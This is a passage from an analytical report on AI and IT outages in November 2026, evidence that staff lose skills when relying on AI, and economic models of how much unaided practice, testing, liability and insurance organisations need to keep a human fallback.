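On November 12, Microsoft's email service and many of its other office products went down around the world. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a defect in the Windows software on the servers that direct traffic to its email system. The defect had been there for months, but it was exposed only when three ordinary conditions coincided: servers were out of use for planned maintenance, extra traffic had been moved over from the Teams messaging service, and it was the busiest part of the North American day. When some servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. The outage shows both of Perrow's properties, because harmless conditions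 combined in a way nobody had foreseen and a normally helpful safeguard spread the failure faster than engineers could respond.

The Microsoft outage disrupted businesses, hospitals, courts and airlines in at least 74 countries, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026). Millward's *Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) reports that after more than 30 hours most services were recovering, but Microsoft had not yet declared the outage fully resolved. Some companies fell back on telephone calls, according to Kerner's *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* (2026). Phones were a weaker fallback for companies that ran them through Teams, which was also disrupted at first.

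Most users could not open their mailboxes, and most messages arrived late. Microsoft says it eventually delivered every queued business email, so the lasting harm came from the delay. It is unclear how badly the delay affected Microsoft's customers.

During the outage, most requests to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant, also failed or timed out. Copilot Cowork, a related product, may have kept answering but could not read mail, files or calendars held in the email system. A fault in the ordinary software around an AI can therefore make it useless even when the model itself works. A register that lists only the model provider would not cover such faults.

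The next afternoon, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country after instability spread to 17 of its 22 regional air traffic control centres, as Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. A contractor had been replacing old copper wire with fibre at a remote site when messages began to flood the network. Controllers had gaps in radar and in radio contact with aircraft. Planes already in the air landed using what the transportation secretary called "well-known procedures", according to Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*.

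The FAA's fallback was to do only what could not wait. It kept guiding aircraft safely to the ground but halted departures. *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the agency's account, says the FAA acted "out of an abundance of caution". The ground stop resembles the automatic shutdown that Bainbridge recommended where stopping is simple, except that stopping an airline network is expensive.

The stop lasted from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m., but the delays and cancellations went on for three days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places and the airlines had little spare capacity. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers. Counts of cancellations vary. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) gives nearly 10,000 for the stop and its aftermath. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability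 Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that the FAA counted about 12,462 on November 13, but said that not all of them resulted from the stop.

### Whether AI played a part in November

Nobody has produced evidence that AI caused either failure. Microsoft says that AI tools did not cause its outage and that it found no sign of an attack. Only Microsoft can examine the servers, so outsiders cannot check these claims, but its account is detailed and explains the pattern of failures without AI as a cause.

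The FAA's case drew more suspicion because only three days earlier the agency had expanded SMART, a new $875 million AI system for planning air traffic, to the whole country. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that government officials and the company that designed SMART deny a connection, though both have an interest in doing so. Still, SMART analyses schedules and weather and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers to consider. It does not direct aircraft, and a fault that began with wiring and routers can be explained without it.

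The exact cause is still disputed. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames two types of router that could not work together. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which made a device L3Harris had installed, told Burke that the device worked as configured and did not fail. On December 1, EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cited an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry who said investigators had reached no final conclusion.

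AI has a stronger link to other failures that month. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner connected outages at several large banks and the National Security Agency to badly applied security patches. AI tools now find software flaws so quickly that technical staff rush out fixes without testing them all. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its staff with the work. Some of Forlini's interviewees blame poor management of the patches, while another sees the outages as temporary disruption that comes with repairing old software. Either way, AI may be making ordinary computers fail more often for now, even at organisations that use little AI in their own services.

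### Who coped

The organisations that coped best had equipment that people could work by hand. Ukrainian crews could close a breaker at a substation without a computer, and Hydro's smelters could keep making metal. Even a skilled office worker could not have delivered Microsoft's email by hand, and could only use something else, such as a telephone.

The replacement also had to be independent of the system that failed. Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work* that the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as its main ones, so a single fault could reach both. Similarly, staff can't follow a manual procedure if the only copy is on the failed server. An organisation can check for such dependencies by listing the networks, suppliers and logins each fallback needs.

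Staff needed to know the old way of working. Hydro could call on people who had run the machines before computers did, including some who had retired. That source of skill is shrinking, as Bainbridge feared in 1983, and retired workers will not be available for long. Their skills will be lost unless they teach someone else first.

They also needed information they could read without the computers. This is partly why Hydro's made-to-order factories and Ireland's hospitals suffered more than Ukraine's grid. A technician can see whether a breaker is open, but a doctor can't see which drugs a patient is allergic to. Printing a list of the next few days' orders or appointments every day costs little, and it would have told staff whom to expect and whom to call.

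These comparisons use a few well-known cases, and the organisations differed in many ways besides their fallbacks. The Irish attack affected far more computers than the Ukrainian one, and a hospital is harder to run by hand than a substation. The cases are more useful for deciding what to check than for predicting how much of a service would keep running.

Losing an AI should be easier to cope with than a ransomware attack in one respect, because the organisation's other computers usually keep working. Staff can still open records, send messages and look up last week's decisions. A hospital without its AI triage tool is much better off than Irish hospitals were during the ransomware attack of May 2021.

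In another respect it could be harder. The Ukrainian, Norwegian and Irish organisations had all worked by hand before they had computers, so they had old procedures to return to and some staff who remembered them. A service designed around AI from the start may never have had a manual procedure, a paper form or an employee who has done the whole job. Its staff would be like the undergraduate who had never written a program without ChatGPT. They would have to invent a way of working while customers waited, unless someone had already written and tested one.

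## Keeping staff able to do the work unaided

A manual procedure only helps if someone can carry it out. Experienced employees may have lost the skill through disuse, which researchers call deskilling, and newer ones may never have learned it because the AI was always there. Practice alone may restore a lost skill, but someone who never had it needs teaching, which takes longer. Bainbridge expected both problems in 1983, and researchers have since looked for them in doctors, pilots, programmers and school pupils.

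### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Clinics track the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The AI came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

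In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found an adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was no higher than their rate before it was introduced.

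The study was observational, so something other than the AI could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose by about three quarters. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

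The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, and unusually high results tend to come down anyway. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others responded with letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Three of the study's researchers replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

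Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period of AI use. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a centre that had AI in only half its examination rooms. That study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

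| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On AI-free days, while still using AI on other days | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | In the months after they stopped using AI | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Less experienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant |
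| Okumura and colleagues | 53 with a range of detection rates | In rooms without AI, over three years | Did not decline |

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the studies measured doctors' performance at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had months to readjust after losing it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in unaided performance may disappear once the AI is gone. The Polish timing is more relevant to planning a fallback, because staff will have been using the AI until shortly before an outage. Even if the decline lasted only a month, almost any outage would end before staff had recovered.

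The Norwegian study also doesn't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. It counted only polyps that the doctor judged to be at least 5 millimetres across, so it would have missed a decline in spotting smaller ones. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the loss there may have been mostly in detecting less dangerous growths. Pedersen and colleagues point out a problem with the study by Okumura and colleagues: doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, which could hide an effect of the AI.

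*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and doctors' diagnoses and classes the Polish result as a "signal", its label for findings that rest on a single study or a weak design. That seems fair. A hospital has good reason to check its own doctors for a similar drop, but it can't assume there has been one.

### Skills that people never learn

The evidence about learners is stronger, because researchers could assign the AI at random. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand pupils and gave some of them AI tutors for mathematics practice. The experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

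Pupils with an ordinary chatbot got 48% better grades during practice than pupils without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away, the same pupils did 17% worse than those who had never had it, because they had relied on it and learned less. Another group had a chatbot instructed to protect learning, for example by giving hints instead of answers. Their practice grades were 127% better, and they largely avoided the later harm.

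*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Half had an AI assistant, and the others had documentation and web search (The Decoder, *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why*). In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

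The largest gap was on debugging, or working out why code fails, a skill programmers need to check the AI's work and to carry on without it. The quiz followed only one short learning session, so we can't tell whether the AI group would have caught up over months of ordinary work.

Neither experiment shows anyone losing a skill, since the pupils and programmers were learning something new. Of the AI studies discussed here, only the Polish one found worse performance in people who had already mastered the task.

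People may also keep a skill but give up sooner when using it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. After help from an AI, participants did worse on their own and were more likely to give up. Liu attributes this to AI getting people used to immediate answers. If the effect carries over to work, staff may struggle with three days of slow manual cases even if they know how to do each one.

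### What pilots forget, and a firm that had to relearn its accounts

Pilots have worked with capable automation for much longer than doctors or programmers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues of airline pilots who relied on automation. Their ability to control the aircraft by hand had held up fairly well, but the thinking that hand-flying requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and what it must do next, had held up less well.

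An older review by Arthur and colleagues found the same pattern more generally, with unused skills fading faster when they depend on thinking and accuracy than when they are physical. This is a problem for offices, because a loan officer's or claims handler's skill is almost entirely mental, whereas the retired workers who came back to help Norsk Hydro run its machines had partly physical skills to draw on.

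Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues had also linked pilots' manual handling to how much they had flown recently. These studies can't prove that practice improved performance, because good pilots may choose to fly by hand more often. Still, managers who rely on veterans to take over when the AI fails should check when those veterans last did the work themselves.

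In a 2018 study, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined a firm that had given up its accounting automation. Its staff found that they no longer knew the work and had to relearn it. Frimpong draws on this study to argue that switching a system off doesn't bring back lost ability. The case shows that people can forget how to do routine office work without noticing until they need to do it, though one firm isn't enough to establish how common the problem is.

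### Making practice compulsory

People are poor at limiting their own use of AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study by Poulidis and colleagues in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood how it would hurt them later. Advising staff to keep practising their skills will therefore probably not be enough.

Some regulators set a minimum amount of recent practice, which Gan and Gan call a practice floor. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each calendar quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Each year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90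 days.

The reactor rule is the better model for a hospital or bank. It requires whole shifts, so people practise handovers and quiet periods as well as difficult moments. It also lets people who have lapsed requalify, and the yearly test shows whether the practice has worked. Three take-offs and landings mainly exercise control of the aircraft, the skill that Casner and colleagues found lasts best.

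An organisation that copied the reactor rule would need to change it to count only hours worked without the AI, because staff can approve the AI's output for whole shifts without practising the underlying skill. Nobody knows how many of these hours a radiologist or a fraud analyst needs. A manager could start with a guess, such as one unaided day a month, and adjust it according to test results.

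Organizations also need to record how often staff work without automation. In 2013 the FAA, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include more hand-flying in normal flights and training. Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use automation also stayed proficient without it. The agency also had little ability to find out how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether its advice had changed anything. A company that tells staff to do some cases without AI but doesn't log which ones won't be able to tell whether its instruction changed anything either.

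### Simulators and cases without AI

Simulators let people practise events that nobody would stage in a working reactor or an aircraft carrying passengers. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 study by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation combined with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. An office can make a cheap simulator from its own closed cases with known outcomes by removing the AI's scores and having staff decide the cases again. Staff then learn quickly what they got wrong. Any designed exercise may miss some of the range of cases that turn up in routine work, so the office should draw most of the files at random instead of choosing the interesting ones.

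The alternative is to do some live work without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off practice", in routine work or in simulation. They don't consider every loss of practice harmful, because doctors who spend less effort spotting polyps may spend more judging them. Losing practice becomes dangerous when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need if the AI were missing or wrong.

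The evidence is mixed on whether doing some live work without AI preserves skill. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, but their detection rate fell. At the centre that Okumura and colleagues studied, half the rooms had no AI and detection held up. If the Polish fall was real, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. This may be because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma in live work usually doesn't find out. Doctors who practise on cases with known answers can be told what they missed.

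Practising without AI on real patients can also harm them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect that the trials overstate the gain, because the doctors in them may have become worse at working without AI. But if even half of the gain is real, some patients examined without AI will go home with an adenoma that it would have caught. Where an error could do serious harm, practising on simulated cases is safer.

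For newcomers, the simplest remedy is to delay access to the AI. Singh and colleagues report that institutions already do this by setting a minimum number of unaided cases before access and by widening access in stages. The experiments with pupils and programmers support delaying access, since people in both learned less when the AI was available from the start. The Norwegian study is also consistent with this. Its less experienced doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. The AI raised their detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it, and they were no worse afterwards. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who had trained with AI from their first day, so it can't show that the early unaided practice protected them.

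### Deciding before the AI does

Staff can keep using the AI and still practise on every case if they have to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. A radiologist, for example, would record a reading of the scan before looking at what the software had marked. Singh and colleagues report that Shell similarly requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI on it.

The best evidence for this approach is an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 people, described in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025). Screens that forced people to think harder about the AI's recommendations reduced overreliance more than screens that simply explained the recommendations, but people liked the more demanding screens less. The experiment didn't test whether people could still do the task alone months later, so nobody yet knows how well the method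 preserves skill.

Having staff record their own judgement before they see the AI's may also become less effective over time. Budzyń and colleagues mention a study of mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Someone who knows that the AI will answer soon may enter any plausible judgement just to get past the screen. A manager can look for signs of this, such as first judgements that are entered within a few seconds or are almost always "normal".

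Teaching staff about AI's weaknesses is easier than any of these remedies but can't replace them. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

### Testing people without the AI

In a Boston Consulting Group survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. But leaders can easily miss deskilling or imagine it, because the figures they normally see measure how people perform with AI. In the Turkish experiment, a teacher who looked only at practice grades would have seen a large improvement in the pupils who were learning least.

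To find out whether staff can work without the AI, a manager has to test them without it repeatedly. Van de Sande and colleagues advise hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Shaoshan Liu and colleagues recommend periodic unaided tasks, especially for less experienced workers, to show whether the AI is helping them learn or hiding a loss of skill. The first test should take place before the AI is introduced, because later scores mean little without a baseline. If the AI is already in use, the manager can still test now and watch for changes.

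Ordinary results from live work are usually too noisy to show a decline in unaided skill. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, a clinic would need roughly 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it, far more than one doctor does in a few months. Testing staff on cases with planted errors requires far fewer cases. If ten people each spend a day on 20 old cases, half of which contain an error, they have 100 chances in total to catch one. That is enough to distinguish a fall in the share caught from 80% to 65% from bad luck, but not a fall from 80% to 75%. Each person sees only ten errors, which is too few to judge anyone individually.

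The other ten cases in each person's set are just as important. Someone who marks every case as faulty will catch every error but be useless in an outage, so the test has to count false alarms as well as errors caught. It should also record how long people take, so the organisation can use a measured speed in its staffing calculation.

A second round of testing with the AI on, including some cases where its answer is wrong, can distinguish staff who lack the skill from those who defer to the AI. People who catch errors when working alone but miss them when using the AI still have the skill, and having to decide before seeing its answer may help them. People who miss the errors in both rounds need practice or teaching, and the organisation should not count them towards the staff needed for its minimum service until they pass.

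How often to repeat the test depends on how fast the skill fades, which varies by task and has been measured by few organisations. The reactor and airline rules both use periods of about three months, which is a reasonable interval to start with. If scores hold steady for a year, the manager can test less often. If scores fall from one quarter to the next, staff need more unaided work, and the fallback plan should assume that fewer people can do the job without the AI until scores recover.

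## How much backup skill is worth paying for

An organisation has to decide how much its staff should practise working without AI. Suppose a claims office has an AI that settles 90 of every 100 claims correctly, and clerks who would settle 60 correctly without it. Giving the clerks some of the claims the AI could settle makes the office's results slightly worse now, but keeps the clerks in practice for when the AI fails. Several economic models from 2026 examine this trade-off. Their numbers are illustrative, so the models are more useful for seeing what should raise or lower the amount of practice than for setting it.

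### What practice costs today

Singh and colleagues model a firm that chooses what share of its work to route through people even though the AI could do it alone. They call this share engagement. They also separate two kinds of AI progress. Capability is how much of the work the AI gets right when it functions, and reliability is how often it functions. Outages and cases the AI can't handle both reduce reliability.

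In the model, *α* (alpha) is the AI's capability, *π* (pi) is the chance that it fails, *s* is the share of the work a clerk would get right unaided, and *h* is the clerk's engagement, from 0 to 1. Output is *s* when the AI fails and *α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*) when it works, where *δ* (delta) is how far a fully engaged clerk moves the result from the AI's level towards their own. With *δ* at 0.05, as in one of the paper's examples, full engagement lowers the claims office's output from 90 correct claims in 100 to 88.5.

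A firm whose workers can't leave gets nothing in return for this loss until the AI fails. The amount of skill it keeps therefore depends on how reliable it expects the AI to become, not how capable. If a new version makes better decisions but fails just as often, the firm has no reason to cut practice.

### How much practice keeps skill steady

Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, takes an equation from the same model to describe how skill changes from one period to the next:

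*s′* = *s* + (*α* − *s*)(1 − *π*)[*φπh* − *γ*(1 − *h*)]

*s′* is skill in the next period, *φ* (phi) is how fast people learn, and *γ* (gamma) is how fast they forget. Inside the square brackets, *φπh* is learning, which grows with the share of work people do and with how often the AI fails. *γ*(1 − *h*) is forgetting, which grows with the share left to the AI. The two terms in front scale both effects by the gap between the AI and the worker and by how often the AI works.

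If *γ* = 0.1, *φ* = 2 and the AI fails 10% of the time, a clerk who gets 60 claims in 100 right would fall to about 57 after one period with no engagement, or rise to about 65 after one period engaged on every claim.

Skill holds steady when learning equals forgetting, or *φπh* = *γ*(1 − *h*). Solving for *h*, the share of work that people must do to maintain their skill, gives *h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*). If the AI's failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, this share rises from 33% to 83%.

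We can also use the model to work out when engagement is worthwhile. We ignore wages and discounting, and assume that a case handled while the AI is down is worth *m* times an ordinary case. Each unit of engagement adds skill in proportion to *φπ* + *γ*, and the firm uses that skill a fraction *π* of the time, so engagement is worthwhile if *m* is greater than *δ*/[*π*(*φπ* + *γ*)]. The table keeps *δ* at 0.05.

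| AI's failure rate | Share of work needed to hold skill steady | How many ordinary cases a case during a failure must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 50% | 5 |
| 1% | 83% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 490 |

As the AI becomes more reliable, keeping people ready takes up a larger share of the work and is useful less often. An emergency department might still meet the threshold of 42, but an office that handles routine correspondence would not, because a missed emergency does far more harm than a delayed letter. The figures in the last column are somewhat too high because they include the benefit of skill for only one period.

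### If people learn from more than failures

The rise from 33% to 83% depends on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. This would mean that a clerk who works through a whole claim learns nothing if the AI would have got it right, which is hard to believe. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) relaxes the assumption by letting people also learn from checking correct answers. If people learn a tenth as much from a correct answer as from a failure, the share needed rises only from 21% to 31%. If they learn half as much, it rises only from 8% to 9%.

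Bauer suspects that people learn little from checking an AI's work. The evidence is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. This shows how readily people defer to an AI, but the experiment didn't measure how much they learn.

Simulators could let clerks practice handling failures no matter how reliable the AI is. If the claims office plants a simulated failure in one of every ten claims that clerks work on, and these teach as much as real ones, the share of claims they need to work on stays at 33% however rarely the real AI fails. Clerks might need even less live work if they spent a few hours practicing only on failures.

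The budget therefore depends more on how much people learn outside real failures than on any other number in the equation. Bauer calculates that without such learning, people would have to do 75% of the work in software development and 92% in radiology to keep their skills. A hospital that followed the radiology figure would give up most of the time its AI saves. Bauer set the inputs by judgement from published studies. In one variation, people learn half as much from correct answers, which lowers the radiology figure to 67%.

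Another weakness of the equation is that a worker as good as the AI never gets worse, because it multiplies forgetting by the gap between the AI's skill and the worker's. This conflicts with evidence from pilots that experts lose skills they don't use, so the equation may be more accurate for people who are still learning than for experts.

### Which workers get the practice

In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm that wants workers' skill only as a fallback, and whose workers can't leave, trains its weakest workers most. They gain more from each hour of practice because they have more to learn, and the firm pays less for the skill they gain because wages rise faster at the top of the scale. The firm picks a target level of skill, gives as much practice as it can to everyone well below it, and gives none to people who would stay above it anyway.

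The target for backup skill can be low. In one of the paper's examples, the AI gets half of a standard workload right and fails 45% of the time at first and 35% later. The formula gives a target of about 25%, half the AI's level. That level is cheapest for the firm, but it could be well below what patients or customers need during an outage.

The case for training the weakest workers most also assumes that every worker is needed when the AI fails, because each works alone in the model. An organisation that needs only 150 of its 300 staff to run its minimum service may do better to keep up the skills of its best 150.

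Competition for workers can reverse the pattern. Singh and colleagues consider two firms that pay the same market wage, so workers choose between them partly by how much skill each job builds. Engagement therefore also helps a firm attract staff. It works best on people who are nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future pay the most. A firm may then give most of its practice to its strongest workers, and end up with excellent veterans but juniors who can't take over.

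Competition also changes how the firm responds to better AI. A more capable AI now raises engagement, because workers can learn more from it and prefer jobs that teach them. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement, which may be highest when the AI fails fairly often but not constantly.

### A better checker can leave a weaker reserve

In that model, a worker less skilled than the AI adds nothing while the AI is working. Gan and Gan instead study work in which people and an AI checker look for the same errors, such as faults in software changes, so human skill helps even while the checker is running. Detection depends on the total evidence from basic tests, staff and the checker. Evidence usually has diminishing returns, so the more the checker supplies, the less extra human skill adds. An organisation with a better checker therefore has less reason to pay for staff practice.

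They compare three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each bears the full cost of the errors it misses and correctly foresees how its staff's skills will fade. The table shows what happens if the checker fails after a long period of working well.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught after ten periods of rebuilding |
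|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Each of these organisations has chosen the plan with the lowest average cost. Over a long period that includes outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. But during outages it does much worse, missing 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest.

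Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what goes wrong during an outage. The comparison assumes that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is working. But a botched software update could disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time, and an attacker could wait for an outage to strike. In either case, more errors would arrive just when the organisation with the best checker catches only about one in five.

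### Retraining comes too late

Gan and Gan show with simple arithmetic why letting skills fade and retraining people once the AI is gone doesn't provide a reserve. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1 throughout an outage, loses 10% of its skill each month, and has to wait four months before new training helps. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73 before the first training takes effect. To stay at 1 or above, it has to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372.

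In general, the starting level of skill must be the required level divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1, where *q* is the share of skill that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before training helps. The buffer above the required level can be smaller if people already in training will finish in time, or if working by hand during the outage keeps staff in practice. It must be larger if experienced staff are resigning.

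This buffer matters when the AI is unavailable for months, for example because a model has been withdrawn. People don't lose a tenth of a skill in 72 hours, so for an outage of that length the organisation only needs to count the people who can already do the work.

### What a guaranteed minimum costs

The plan with the lowest average cost may leave an organisation unable to cope during an outage, so the organisation may want to guarantee a minimum level of skill. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of always having enough skill to catch at least half of all errors without the checker. This requirement raises the total cost by about 15% with the best checker, but not at all with the weakest or intermediate one, because the cheapest plan already meets it.

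The guarantee looks affordable. In the model's units, it raises the cost per period with the best checker from 0.70 to 0.81, compared with 1.20 for the intermediate checker. The organisation gives up about a fifth of what it saved by upgrading, and can always catch at least 50% of errors when an outage starts. For a stricter guarantee of 90%, the organisation with the intermediate checker would need about 3.4 times the skill it has.

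With a guarantee, the organisation also doesn't have to estimate how often the AI will fail and for how long, which may not be clear from its own history. Average uptime can't replace those estimates, because the value of backup skill also depends on whether outages persist. In the paper's example, the checker is down a fifth of the time, and a first unit of skill is worth 2.46 if each period's outage is independent of the last, but 4.38 during an outage if outages tend to persist.

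Staff can also catch more errors during an outage by flagging more cases as suspicious. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, the share of errors it catches at the start of an outage rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra training. But in a batch of 2,000 sound cases, staff would then have 400 false alarms instead of 100, when they are already short of people.

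### Why a firm may keep too little

A firm may keep less skill than society would want because other people suffer part of the harm when its AI fails. A bank's customers lose house purchases, and a hospital's patients go undiagnosed. Gan and Gan compare an organisation that pays for all the harm from missed errors with one that pays for 30% of it. With the intermediate checker, the organisation that pays for 30% keeps less than a quarter as much skill as the other, and catches 23% of errors at the start of an outage, compared with the other's 50%.

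Trained workers can also leave. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms won't pay for skills that their workers can take to any employer. Singh and colleagues similarly find that when workers give little weight to how much a job teaches them, firms engage people less than a firm whose workers can't leave. In one example, two identical firms end up with opposite policies. The firm that trains nobody earns 7.732 per worker, against 7.465 for the one that trains fully, because it can later hire people its rival trained. The AI in that example fails 72% of the time at first, so the example shows only that free-riding is possible.

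When a trained worker moves to a rival, the firm that paid for the training loses the skill, but the skill still protects the rival's customers. Society therefore has more reason to pay for the training than the firm does. Firms won't necessarily train too little, though, since a firm that competes hard for ambitious workers may train them more than it would just to have a backup for its AI.

### What liability can correct

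Making firms pay for the harm they cause would correct the first problem but would not guarantee a minimum level of backup skill. In Gan and Gan, the organisation with the best checker already pays for all the harm, and it still catches only 21.5% of errors when its checker fails.

Liability might also help clients recognise firms with skilled staff. Clients can't judge staff skill from the finished work, because the AI makes everyone's work look good. But a firm whose staff catch the AI's mistakes expects to pay less compensation, so it can afford to promise more. Bauer says such promises work only if clients can prove that the firm failed, the firm has the money to pay, and courts enforce the promise.

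Suppose a mistake costs a client €100,000, and the client could prove it only half the time. The firm would have to promise €200,000 to cover the loss on average. It may not have that much, and US courts generally won't enforce agreed damages well above the loss. English courts allow more between businesses, and Bauer uses a range of 1.2 to 4 times the loss. The mistake is also harder to prove if the client checks the work with an AI built on the same model as the firm's, because that AI may miss the same things. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them.

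Existing contracts show little sign of firms competing in this way. Bauer cites a review of 16,140 business-software agreements signed between June 2025 and June 2026. Nearly all of them capped liability at a multiple of the fees, and in 96% of those the multiple was one. A client can't judge a particular supplier's staff from a promise that almost every supplier makes. Hospitals can't signal skill through liability either if they pay into a shared compensation fund at rates unrelated to their own record, which is how Bauer models England's National Health Service.

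### What insurance can correct

Insurance lets a firm promise more than it could pay from its own funds. It can also weaken the firm's reason to keep its staff in practice, because the insurer pays for part of the losses from problems they miss. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, argues that insurers could counter this by inspecting training logs, drills and staff rosters, and charging lower premiums to firms with skilled staff.

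In Bauer's model, however, an insurer acting alone never inspects firms. Inspection costs money, and an insurer that charges every firm in a profession the same rate would also lose the extra premium that skilled firms pay on behalf of weak ones. More cover without inspection doesn't help clients tell skilled firms from weak ones. Bauer recommends a standard for disclosing or documenting inspections, so that firms and clients who want inspections could pay for them.

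Insurers also began to exclude generative AI from some US liability policies in January 2026. Bauer estimates that a promise could signal skill in twelve of the 24 combinations of work and country considered, and that exclusions like these cut that number to four. The estimate assumes a fairly high chance that the client's checker misses the same errors as the firm's AI. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and discloses this interest in the papers.

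Liability and insurance seem too indirect to rely on for essential services. They work only if courts, clients and insurers can all find out whether staff still have the backup skill, and someone who can find that out could instead require staff to pass a test of minimum skill.

### Data that would test these models

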